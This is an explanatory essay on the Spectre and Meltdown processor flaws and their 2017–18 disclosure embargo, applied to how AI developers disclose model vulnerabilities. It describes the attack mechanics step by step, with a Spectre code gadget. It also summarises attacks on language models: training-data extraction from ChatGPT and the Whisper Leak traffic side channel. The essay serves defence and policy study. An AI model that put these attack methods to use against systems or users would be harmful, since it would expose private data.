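# Spectre and Meltdown as lessons for AI: coordinated disclosure and hidden system assumptions

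## How Spectre and Meltdown worked

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in the design of computer processors that let an attacker read data that should be inaccessible, such as passwords and encryption keys. The vulnerable chips were in billions of devices. Researchers published the flaws in January 2018, after the affected companies had worked on them in secret for months. People who write about AI cite the flaws for two reasons. Competing companies had to handle a shared danger before the public knew of it, as AI developers might also have to. The processors also leaked secrets while computing every answer correctly, which makes them a standard example of a system that fails even though its parts meet their specifications.

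### Caches, speculation and the two levels of a processor

A processor works much faster than main memory, and fetching one value from there can take several hundred clock cycles, the processor's basic time steps. To shorten the wait, designers add caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. The first time a program reads a value, the processor fetches it from main memory and keeps a copy in the cache. A second read uses the copy and finishes much sooner. A program can therefore time a read to tell whether the data was already in the cache. This timing is a side channel, a way to learn secret data from a by-product of computation instead of from its output. Researchers had been using cache timing to extract cryptographic keys for more than a decade before 2018.

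Caches do little for data that a program has not used recently, so designers also rely on speculative execution. Suppose a program must do one thing if an account balance is above zero and another if it is not, and the balance is still on its way from memory. The processor predicts the outcome from the results of earlier tests, saves a checkpoint and runs ahead along the predicted path. If the prediction is right, it keeps the results and has saved several hundred cycles. If not, it returns to the checkpoint and takes the other path, finishing about when it would have if it had waited. Speculative execution in the broader sense also includes running ahead past an instruction that turns out to be illegal, which specialists call out-of-order execution.

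Engineers describe a processor on two levels. The architecture is the behaviour that software can rely on: what each instruction does, which values end up in memory and in the registers (the processor's own working slots), and which memory a program may read. The microarchitecture is the internal machinery that produces this behaviour, including caches and predictors. After a wrong prediction, the processor restores its registers as though the mistaken path had never run, so the error has no effect at the architectural level. But the processor does not remove any data that the mistaken path loaded into the cache. Designers assumed this was safe because the contents of a cache affect how fast a program runs but not what it computes.

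### Meltdown: a forbidden read

The kernel is the core of an operating system and handles the data of every program on the machine. Before 2018, the major operating systems kept the kernel's memory inside each running program's address space, the set of memory addresses the program can refer to. This made switching between the program and the kernel quick, and the system marked the kernel's memory as off limits to the program. On Linux and Apple's OS X, the kernel's part of the address space covered all of the machine's physical memory, so only that marking prevented a program from reading everything in it.

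Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Meltdown*, showed that many Intel processors fetched the data first and acted on the failed permission check slightly later. The attack uses that gap:

1. The attacker's program sets aside 256 pages of its own memory, each 4,096 bytes long, and makes sure that none of them is in the cache.
2. The program reads one byte at a forbidden kernel address. The processor will reject the read, but for a moment the byte is available internally.
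3. The next instructions, already running speculatively, use the byte as a page number and read from that page of the attacker's own memory. Part of the page enters the cache.
4. The processor raises an error and discards the byte, along with everything computed from it. The attacker has prepared the program to survive the error.
5. The program times a read from each of the 256 pages.

Each of the 256 values a byte can have, from 0 to 255, has its own page. Processors often load neighbouring data in advance, but not across a page boundary, so this spacing avoids false signals. If the secret byte is 84, the code for a capital T, step 3 multiplies 84 by 4,096 and reads at position 344,064, where page 84 begins. In step 5, the read from page 84 is fast, while the other 255 go to main memory and are slow, so the attacker learns that the byte is 84. Lipp and colleagues first tried the method on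 a value of 84 that they had supplied themselves, in an instruction that should never have run because an error came before it. Only page 84 showed the short access time of a cached read.

An attacker who repeats this for each address can copy all of the kernel's memory. The speed depends on a race between step 3 and the error in step 4. When the data was already in the cache nearest the processor's core, Lipp and colleagues read up to 582 kilobytes per second on an Intel Core i7-8700K, with an error rate as low as 0.003 percent. They read uncached data at less than 10 bytes per second on most machines, but reached 3.2 kilobytes per second after finding ways to bring it closer to the core beforehand. For these measurements they sent one bit at a time, because timing all 256 pages takes far longer than the speculative read. They also recovered passwords from the password manager of a running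 Firefox browser and read memory across containers, the lightweight partitions that cheaper hosting companies use to separate customers.

Lipp and colleagues reported that Intel designs since 2010 were vulnerable, and they reproduced the attack on a Samsung phone chip. The attack failed on AMD's processors and the other ARM-based cores they tried, although ARM listed its Cortex-A75 as also affected. The harmless trial with the value 84 did work on AMD and ARM chips, so those processors evidently ran ahead past an error too. Lipp and colleagues suggest that these processors may check the permission before fetching the data. If so, Meltdown resulted from one design choice that most of Intel's competitors had not made.

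### Spectre: a check that comes too late

A Spectre attack involves no forbidden read. The attacker induces a victim program to fetch, speculatively, data that the victim is fully entitled to read, and to leave a trace of it in the cache. Kocher, Horn and colleagues, in *Spectre Attacks*, built variant 1 on the bounds check, a routine test that an item exists in a list before the program fetches it. Their example is two lines long:

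```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];
```

This code contains no programming error. The number x comes from outside the program, for instance in a user's request. The first line checks that x is smaller than the length of the list `array1`. If it is, the second line fetches item x and uses its value to choose a place in another list, `array2`.

The attacker first runs the code repeatedly with valid numbers so that the branch predictor, the circuit that records how past tests came out, will predict that the check succeeds. The attacker then makes sure the length of `array1` is not in the cache and supplies an x far beyond the end of the list, chosen so that `array1[x]` falls on a secret byte elsewhere in the victim's memory. While the processor waits for the length, it follows the prediction, fetches the secret byte, multiplies it by 4,096 and reads the corresponding page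 of `array2`. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor rewinds, but the page of `array2` it read is still in the cache. If the secret byte was 84, page 84 is the one in the cache. An attacker without direct access to `array2` can look for the cached page by calling the victim's code again and timing it.

On a laptop with an Intel i7-4650U, an unoptimised version of the attack read about 10 kilobytes per second with an error rate below 0.01 percent. The processor speculated so far ahead that the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the check and the leaking read. A JavaScript version let a website read private memory from the Chrome process it ran in. Kocher and colleagues found the flaw on every Intel generation they tested, from Ivy Bridge to Kaby Lake, on AMD's Ryzen, and on ARM-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm.

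Variant 2 exploits a different prediction, the destination of a jump whose address the program computes as it runs. The processor predicts this destination from earlier jumps. The predictors that Kocher and colleagues examined did not separate one program's jumps from another's, so an attacker could train the predictor from a separate program and make the victim speculatively run a chosen fragment of code in the victim's own memory. The misdirection succeeded 99.7 percent of the time in a test on the same laptop chip. Such an attack could read the host computer's memory from inside a rented virtual machine at 1,809 bytes per second.

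### Why one flaw closed and the other did not

The fix for Meltdown removes nearly all kernel memory from a program's address space while the program runs, so a speculative read of a forbidden address returns no data. A group that included several of Meltdown's discoverers had proposed this change, called KAISER, in 2017 to stop attackers from finding out where the kernel keeps its data. Linux developers adopted the idea as kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), and Microsoft and Apple built their own versions. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that KAISER stopped the leak, except from a small part of kernel memory that must stay in the address space on Intel-type processors. That part holds no passwords, but it may hold addresses that would help an attacker.

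KPTI slows programs down because the processor must now change its memory map whenever a program calls the kernel, say to read a file or send data over a network, and change it back afterwards. Programs that call the kernel often slow down the most. *Fallout* (2019), which describes a later attack of the same family, mentions potentially "significant performance losses". Intel has since sold processors that fix Meltdown in hardware. KPTI also protected less than its designers hoped. It assumes that an attacker cannot access memory outside the current address space, and a 2018 attack named Foreshadow broke that assumption on Intel chips.

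Spectre has no such target to remove, because a program needs access to its own data to work. The processor also breaks no rule of its architecture. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (2025) shows this formally, using a mathematical definition of correctness that a processor vulnerable to Meltdown fails but one vulnerable to Spectre satisfies. The attack is hard to distinguish from prefetching, the useful practice of loading data into the cache early, because in both cases the processor loads data that it is allowed to read but that the program has not yet requested. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), by Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues at Google, accordingly called these leaks "not mere bugs".

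Turning speculation off would end Spectre, at a price in speed that hardly anyone would pay. What remains are mitigations, each of which obstructs one step of the attack. Kocher and colleagues reviewed the main ones:

| Mitigation | Step it obstructs | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that halt speculation after every branch | Running ahead | Dramatic loss of speed; Microsoft's compiler added them only where it recognised a dangerous pattern, and missed many |
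| A separate process for each website, as in Chrome | Reaching the secret | Hides other sites' data, but not data within the same process |
| Less precise timers in browsers | Timing the cache | Slows the leak without ending it, since an attacker can average many measurements |
| New Intel and AMD controls on jump prediction | Training the predictor (variant 2) | From a few percent to a factor of four or more, depending on the chip and on how widely the controls apply |
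| Retpoline, a code sequence from Google that replaces the vulnerable jumps | Training the predictor (variant 2) | May be impractical on processors that predict returns by other means |

Kocher and colleagues considered these measures stop-gaps, even in combination. Blocking the cache channel would not be enough, because almost any observable effect of speculation can leak the secret, including how long a multiplication unit stays busy. No architecture defined what speculation may reveal, so programmers could not establish that a piece of code was safe on current chips, let alone future ones. The researchers concluded that a lasting solution would require changes to the architectures themselves.

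### Variants since 2018

Attackers have kept finding ways around the mitigations. *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reports that in August 2026 two MIT researchers defeated protections Intel and AMD had built against Spectre. These protections clear anything an attacker may have planted in the processor before sensitive code uses it. The researchers attacked in the few nanoseconds between the clearing and the use, and read the Linux password file in 18 minutes. AMD issued a fix, while Intel chose to pay a bounty.

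A month later, the research group VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a descendant of variant 2 that affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). It targets just-in-time compilers, which translate code into machine instructions while a program runs. Every major browser and the Linux kernel include such compilers. *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) described how the attack was used to extract the scrambled form of an administrator's password.

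Spectre attacks have worked against Linux even though its developers have spent years on defences. *SpecIBT* (2026) attributes the repeated failures of these defences to over-optimistic assumptions about what an attacker can do, and to their reliance on a combination of compilers, operating systems and hardware features, all of which are hard to get right.

Spectre also affects newer designs. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center and KU Leuven tested commercial chips based on RISC-V, an open architecture that competes with those of Intel and Arm. The faster chips, which run instructions out of order, were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants, and the researchers read kernel memory on one of them at 338 bytes per second. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), software defences written for older architectures do not carry over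 directly, so RISC-V developers have to build much of their protection from scratch.

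## The embargo of 2017 and 2018

The companies that had to fix Spectre and Meltdown used coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher first reports a flaw to those who can fix it, and the public learns of it after an agreed time. Because several independent organisations had to fix these flaws, they required multi-party disclosure. This depends on an embargo, during which everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret. If one company publishes its fix early, attackers can use it to work out the flaw and attack the customers of companies that are still working on theirs. The secret gets harder to keep with every participant, and it is hardest to keep when an open-source project is involved, because such projects write their fixes in public, as jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* points out.

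*Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), a statement to the US Senate, calls disclosure between one researcher and one company "largely a solved problem" and multi-party disclosure unsolved. Manion managed vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that had coordinated disclosures for about 30 years. The companies did not ask CERT/CC to coordinate the disclosure of Spectre and Meltdown.

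### From one email to dozens of companies

Jann Horn, a researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws, emailed Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Horn (2018) gives that date, and Arm later gave the Senate the same one. The email described Spectre and included a working attack. Horn had doubted that Meltdown, which reads kernel memory directly, would work, and he reported it some weeks later, after testing it. According to The Verge's *Keeping Spectre secret* (2018), he asked each chipmaker to assess its own exposure and notify other affected companies, but to share no more than necessary. At the time of the email, he had not yet told the rest of Google.

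Project Zero normally gives companies 90 days before it publishes, which would have meant 30 August. But the repairs involved processors, operating systems, browsers and cloud services, and many had to work together. Intel (2018) wrote in a letter to a committee of the House of Representatives that Project Zero extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies. That was also the day of Microsoft's monthly security update. The companies went public on 3 January, after 216 days instead of the planned 222.

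TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown* said the embargo lasted "almost six months", and Manion gave a similar estimate. The embargo lasted seven months and two days from Horn's first email. The estimate of almost six months is closer for Meltdown, because Horn reported it later.

### Other researchers find the same flaws

In July 2017 Anders Fogh, a malware researcher at the security company G Data, described a failed attempt at an attack like Meltdown. Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer who worked at Cyberus Technology in Germany, discussed the post with friends one evening in late November, went home and had working code by two in the morning. On 3 December a team at Graz University of Technology also got the attack to work. Several of its members had helped to design KAISER. The Taipei Times (2018) reported that both groups contacted Intel at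 about the same time and heard nothing for more than a week. Intel then told them that it already knew about the problem, and at first it did not want their help.

Paul Kocher had independently reported Spectre. In a Wired article quoted by Gruber (2018), the Graz researchers recalled Intel telling them that they were the fourth to report this class of attack within months. Kocher called this "a crazy coincidence". In cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), Fogh argued instead that researchers in this field tend to explore the same unknown territory next because they start from the same published papers.

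The embargo also prompted some of the rediscovery. The Graz researchers had heard Fogh's idea in 2016 and dismissed it because they could not believe Intel would ship such a flaw. In the autumn of 2017 they noticed engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft working hard to get KAISER into Linux. KAISER's stated purpose, hiding the layout of kernel memory, was too minor to justify that effort. Amazon had measured a slowdown of about 400 percent in some operations and still wanted every Linux user to adopt the patch. The researchers concluded the companies knew of a much worse attack and went looking for it.

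All the finders who are known today reported the flaws to the manufacturers. There may have been others who did not.

### How the secret came out

Linux runs most cloud servers, and its developers discuss and publish their changes in the open, so they could keep only the reason for a patch secret. *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* (Corbet, 2017), published on 20 December, traced the public patches back to the end of October. Jonathan Corbet, who edits LWN, a news site for Linux developers, wrote that the work had "all the markings of a security patch" under deadline pressure. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merged the main patches by 30 December, unusually late in the preparation of a new release.

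The patches treated every x86 processor, the family that both Intel and AMD make, as vulnerable. They would have slowed AMD's chips to protect against Meltdown, which did not affect those chips. On 26 December the AMD engineer Tom Lendacky (2017) posted a change to exempt them. He explained publicly that AMD's design did not allow memory references, "including speculative references", to reach more privileged data when that would cause an error. Readers could infer that Intel's design did allow this. Chris Williams of The Register, a technology news site, told The Verge that Lendacky's message made his staff realise how serious the problem was.

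The Register published its story on 2 January. The next morning a researcher known as brainsmoke, who was not part of the embargo, used the rumours to build a working attack and posted a screenshot on Twitter. Google then ended the embargo at 2 p.m. Pacific time. Jake Williams, a security consultant who used to work for the US National Security Agency (NSA), told TechTarget that AMD "basically drew a roadmap to the vulnerabilities", either on purpose or through careless wording. The Register's Williams defended his story by saying that anyone able to exploit the flaw could have worked it out from the same public clues.

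AMD had a commercial reason to speak, because its customers stood to lose speed over a flaw in a competitor's chips and the embargo prevented AMD from explaining how its own chips differed. Cooperation weakened further on the last day, when AMD put out its own statement shortly before Intel's conference call, describing the risk to its products as small or absent. A person familiar with the events told the Taipei Times that Intel had stopped consulting its partners by then. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to last in a case of this size in any event.

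### Who knew and who did not

Intel did not publish a list of the companies it had told about the flaws. The Wall Street Journal identified several of them in a report that Fox Business also ran as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (Kim, 2018) explains to the Senate why Arm told some customers before others. Some of Arm's customers design their own processors to run Arm's instructions, and Arm told them early because only they could assess their designs. Others manufacture Arm's finished designs and did not need to develop anything, so Arm told them last.

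| Organisation | When it learned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD, Arm | 1 June 2017 | Horn |
| Companies that design their own Arm-compatible processors | Within 10 days | Kim |
| Google's incident response team | July 2017 | The Verge |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Lenovo, Alibaba | Before publication | Fox Business |
| Companies that manufacture Arm's finished designs | January 2018 | Kim |
| CERT/CC and US-CERT, the government's public warning service | 3 January 2018 | Intel |

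The NSA did not know of the flaws before publication, according to the White House's top cybersecurity official. Among the open-source operating systems, FreeBSD learned of them in late December and OpenBSD received no advance notice. Manion told the Senate that coordinators sometimes leave out an organisation whose disclosure policy does not fit the embargo, and that this may have happened here. OpenBSD had published its fix for KRACK, an earlier set of Wi-Fi flaws, before other developers were ready.

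In January 2018, four House committee and subcommittee chairmen wrote to seven of the companies, asking them to explain the embargo. The Senate Commerce Committee questioned twelve organisations in February and held a hearing on 11 July. Intel declined to testify at the hearing. Senator John Thune, the committee's chairman, said there that IBM was the only company to report contacting the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

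In its defence, Intel said it had told only companies that could help protect users. It wrote that warning the operators of power plants or hospitals would not have produced fixes sooner and would have made a leak more likely. It considered the danger to industrial control systems low, because an attacker must first run code on the target machine and most such systems do not accept new software. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but the leak came first. Google regarded itself as a neutral finder and let the manufacturers decide whom to tell, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* reported.

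Critics objected most to the order in which Intel told people. Lenovo and Alibaba are Chinese companies, and Jake Williams called it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew of their conversations with Intel, since the authorities routinely monitor such communications. The researchers the Journal interviewed had no evidence of misuse. Alibaba called the suggestion that it had shared information with the government "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo said that a non-disclosure agreement had protected what Intel told it. Including the two companies is easy to justify because a large computer maker and a large cloud company had fixes to deploy, but it is harder to explain why the US government knew less than they did.

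Manion had evidence against the claim that governments leak. He knew of no premature disclosure by US-CERT or the two related government teams he named, and of only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, over tens of thousands of cases. He acknowledged that companies had other reasons for caution. Governments are also customers and regulators, and a company that sells worldwide has to decide which of them to trust and be confident that they will use the information only for defence. Microsoft already had a programme that warned selected governments five days before a disclosure, but the Spectre leak came six days before the planned date, so that warning would have been too late.

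Smaller cloud companies complained that the embargo put them at a commercial disadvantage. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could announce soon after the leak that their cloud customers were largely protected, while DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the cloud provider Joyent, said that others had "a six-month head start". Joyent was probably excluded because there were too many companies of its size to tell them all. Intel's rule of telling those who could help does not explain the exclusion, since Joyent also had machines to protect.

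### Were the fixes ready?

Many were. Microsoft said that 41 of its 45 supported versions of Windows already had fixes, according to Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work*. The largest cloud services had updated most of their machines. Some of the fixes, however, did damage of their own:

- Intel's updates to microcode, the low-level code inside a processor, made computers unstable, and Intel told customers to stop installing them.
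- Microsoft's first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 and Server 2008 let any user read kernel memory and take full control of the computer, which made those machines less secure than before.
- Another Windows update prevented some AMD computers from starting.
- Some antivirus programs stopped working with the new Windows updates, which could also block later security updates.

The early leak explains only part of this. Six more days would hardly have been enough to find and correct the microcode problem. Manion blamed the complexity of the repairs and, in some cases, too little time to prepare. The antivirus trouble came more directly from the secrecy, since The Verge reported that the flaws caught antivirus makers off guard. The secrecy also contributed directly to CERT/CC's first public advice, which was to replace the processor. This correctly described a complete fix but was useless to almost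 everyone. Within days, CERT/CC changed its advice to installing the patches, and its analyst Will Dormann said that earlier notice would have allowed a more accurate document.

No one has shown that attackers used either flaw before January 2018. Intel told the House it had seen no sign of such attacks. But they leave little or no trace in ordinary logs, and Arm told the Senate it could not detect them. A researcher said in Communications of the ACM that "we have no idea" whether the NSA or another country had used the flaw in the years before. The lack of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that the embargo protected anyone during those seven months. The stronger argument for the embargo is that publication in June 2017 would have given every attacker a method that had no fix.

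Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosure, told The Verge that this was "probably the best that could have been done". Manion called the process "reasonably successful" but arguably too concerned with preventing leaks, and wrote that the companies could have informed the US government sooner. The two verdicts are compatible, because the companies produced fixes for an unusually difficult flaw while competing with one another, but could have told CERT/CC and US-CERT some weeks earlier at little extra risk.

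### What changed afterwards

Arm was the first to change its disclosure practice. When researchers found a fourth variant in 2018, Arm briefed the Department of Homeland Security before publication and gave affected manufacturers that used its finished designs about a month's notice.

Written guidance was available at the time. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, published guidelines for multi-party disclosure in June 2017, the month of Horn's email, and revised them in 2020. FIRST advises participants to prepare for an early leak and to use a coordinator where that would help. Manion told the Senate that existing guidance already allowed companies to inform governments sooner. He did not think one global coordinator could handle every case, and suggested a more formal network of national coordinators.

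The Linux developers needed a new procedure for handling embargoed hardware flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, complained in 2018 that Intel had briefed some Linux distributors separately and had not let them talk to one another. Non-disclosure agreements were another obstacle. A reader in LWN's *Comments on "Improving the handling of embargoed hardware-security bugs"* (2018) objected to asking developers to accept legal liability to fix a manufacturer's mistake. In 2019 the kernel project adopted a process in which a manufacturer reports a flaw to a small security team through an encrypted mailing list, and the team brings in the developers who know the relevant code. They promise to respect the embargo under a memorandum of understanding, without signing a non-disclosure agreement.

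Later embargoes have been longer. Daniel Moghimi reported Downfall, a flaw that lets one program read data another has left in a processor's internal registers, to Intel on 24 August 2022 and published it 349 days later, on 8 August 2023. This time the flaw stayed secret until the planned date, and Linux had its changes ready that day. Downfall was easier to contain because it affected only Intel's chips and Intel could fix it with a microcode update. But for almost a year, Intel's customers kept using and buying vulnerable processors without knowing it.

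## What the embargo can teach about flaws in AI systems

Security writers have drawn on both the Spectre flaw and its embargo, but for different purposes. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) cite the flaw to argue that red-teaming of AI systems should become a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Many flaws in AI models have no known fix. For example, researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered to make an image classifier go wrong, for more than a decade and made little progress against them. Programmers can close some software flaws with a small change, but Sinha and colleagues argue that others have no general fix, and Spectre is one of their two main examples. The industry responds to these flaws by blocking known attacks, making others harder and using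 several layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, and suggest that disclosing such flaws may take longer and involve more parties than usual.

The embargo comes up in debates about how long a company should have to repair a flaw. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, sets out new deadlines for Google's Project Zero and names Spectre and Meltdown as rare exceptions to its rules. jericho.blog lists their embargo among those that broke, because one company quietly released its fixes. Both sources discuss flaws in ordinary software and hardware. How well the lessons of 2017 apply to AI models depends on how similar the two kinds of flaw are. In February 2018, soon after Spectre became public, Brundage and colleagues proposed in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* exploring confidential reporting of AI flaws before publication.

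### When secrecy helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against adopting the habits of computer security without examining them. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also drew on computer security, but to argue against the staged release. Aaron Gokaslan, for example, objected that OpenAI was waiting several months when the delay for a software flaw is often about one month.

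Shevlane and Dafoe proposed asking instead what makes a disclosure more useful to defenders than to attackers. They were writing about AI research that people could misuse, but three of their questions also apply to flaws in AI models. The answers differ for processors, models that a developer runs on its own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| | Is there a fix? | Does it reach everyone? | Would attackers find the flaw anyway? |
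|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | For Meltdown; only mitigations for Spectre | Slowly, through many companies | Other researchers did within months |
| Models on the developer's servers | Often only mitigations | Quickly, from one place | Probably, since any customer can probe the model |
| Open-weight models | Often only mitigations | No, because the developer cannot recall copies | Probably, since attackers can also study the model's internals |

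Shevlane and Dafoe explain that it usually makes sense to disclose software flaws after a short delay, because programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it out automatically. They contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete fix was to replace the lock system. Meltdown was closer to a typical software flaw, but Spectre was harder to fix completely, like the flaw in the locks.

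Flaws in AI models, like those in processors, are often hard to fix. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) report on a July 2022 workshop of AI and security specialists. They trace such flaws to the interaction between a model's training data and its training algorithm, so there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. Removing a flaw may require retraining the model, which is expensive, can make the model worse at its ordinary tasks and may introduce new flaws. Developers are therefore more likely to keep a flawed model in service and add mitigations.

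A developer that runs its own model can apply a mitigation for every user at once, which the chipmakers could not do. Open-weight models are much harder to protect because, as Sinha and colleagues note, attackers have full access to them and developers cannot mitigate flaws after release. An embargo could still give the people who run copies time to add their own safeguards, but nobody has a complete list of those people.

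Participants in the workshop disagreed about whether a flaw with no fix calls for more secrecy or less. One suggested more, because publication invites attacks that nothing can stop. Another thought less, because a period of secrecy is useful mainly for encouraging companies to produce a fix, and if none is coming, secrecy only prevents users from protecting themselves. They did not reach a consensus.

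Spectre supports allowing an embargo even when a flaw has no fix, because mitigations also take time, and companies used the embargo to build ones that their customers could not have built. Such an embargo needs a definite end, since waiting longer will not produce a fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording an unfixable weakness as a class, and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. A developer could then keep one attack secret while working on a defence and still warn users about the class.

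### Flaws that several developers share

Two disclosures show what happens when a flaw affects more than one AI company. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) describes an attack that made ChatGPT reproduce training data word for word. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 worth of queries. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. OpenAI could block this particular attack, but models still memorised some of their training data, and models that Google released later had the same weakness. The companies had no general fix to share, and a lack of warning is unlikely to be the explanation because several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

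The other case involved many providers from the start. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft described a side channel in chatbots that send their answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the data packets, which someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider, can use to guess the topic. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to pick out questions about money laundering and tested them on 28 models. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98 percent on a combined measure of how many target conversations they caught and how many of their alarms were correct. The researchers estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, the classifiers would still raise no false alarms for many models, but would catch only 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations.

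The providers responded differently. When Microsoft published the attack in November 2025, it listed OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and itself as having deployed protections. One such protection adds random text to each piece of an answer so that the piece's size reveals less. None of the three defences that McDonald and Bar Or tested stopped the leak completely. Each provider could act without waiting for the others, which made the response easier to coordinate than the one to Spectre. But publication also exposed the customers of any provider that had not acted.

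Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that AI developers need a process for sharing significant risks and mitigations, and cites coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity as a precedent. Their main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This is an improvement on 2017, when the chipmakers had to work out whom to tell after they learned of the flaw. But the agreement covers only members, and a developer outside the Forum can have the same flaw.

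Some outside researchers complain that AI companies make testers sign non-disclosure agreements, which can stop a tester from warning another developer whose model has the same flaw. The Linux kernel's process for handling hardware flaws works without such agreements. AI companies could at least add an exception to theirs that lets testers warn other affected developers in confidence.

### Embargoes when AI also finds the flaws

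An embargo protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw. People took about six months to rediscover Meltdown, and AI models now search for software flaws much faster. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, asked other maintainers whether embargoes still made sense. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that a researcher had found with a language model. He also worried that companies train their models on users' conversations, and that a researcher's question about a secret flaw might therefore help a later user find it. His projects already limited embargoes to 90 days. He added a day later that their procedures were "bursting at the seams" under the number of reports.

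Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, replied in the same discussion that embargoes "now play against security", because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. He did not think attackers needed the best models, since a determined attacker could run a small model several times. He now releases fixes immediately, with revealing details removed from their descriptions. In May, Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several domain-name servers who seemed to agree.

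Anthropic's models had found thousands of flaws in other people's software, and the company at first kept the older practice for disclosing them. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) defended the convention of publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix, because users need time to install updates. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced limits of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting in January 2027. The company explained that the 90-day convention was based on people writing fixes at human speed and rediscovery being unlikely, and that neither was still true. Three days earlier, Project Zero had announced that it would cut its own limit from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

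After a fix appears, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users can update, while Project Zero has dropped its similar waiting period. Silvanovich argues that attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, and that the delay creates "a false sense of secrecy". The Linux patches of 2017 support her argument, since even outsiders without such tools guessed from them that something serious was wrong.

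Neither organisation published a rate of rediscovery when it changed its deadline, though Anthropic reported that the rate was rising, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence that maintainers cannot keep up is better. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some reports that nobody had independently checked may have been false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. Still, a shorter deadline will often expire before a fix exists. Project Zero is lowering its limit in stages because companies warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers.

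Tarreau's approach works when one project can write and release a fix by itself, which the chipmakers could not have done. A 30-day limit starting with Horn's first email would have ended on 1 July 2017, six months before Linux merged its main patches. Both organisations allow for such cases. Silvanovich says that Project Zero will continue to grant rare exceptions, and Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for flaws in critical infrastructure or in technical standards. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic also promises to try to give every maintainer the necessary information before publication when a flaw affects many projects.

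Long embargoes therefore still exist as exceptions, but they are riskier than in 2017. A flaw that takes longer to fix is no harder for others to rediscover. Companies that ask for a seven-month embargo would now need protections they can switch on quickly if the secret comes out, and Silvanovich urges all companies to prepare such measures. The risk of rediscovery also calls for short embargoes on flaws in AI models, and developers that run their own models can meet a short deadline more easily than chipmakers can.

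### Who learns first

In 2017 almost none of the companies warned the US government about Spectre and Meltdown before publication. AI companies did warn it when their models found weaknesses in cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

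*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

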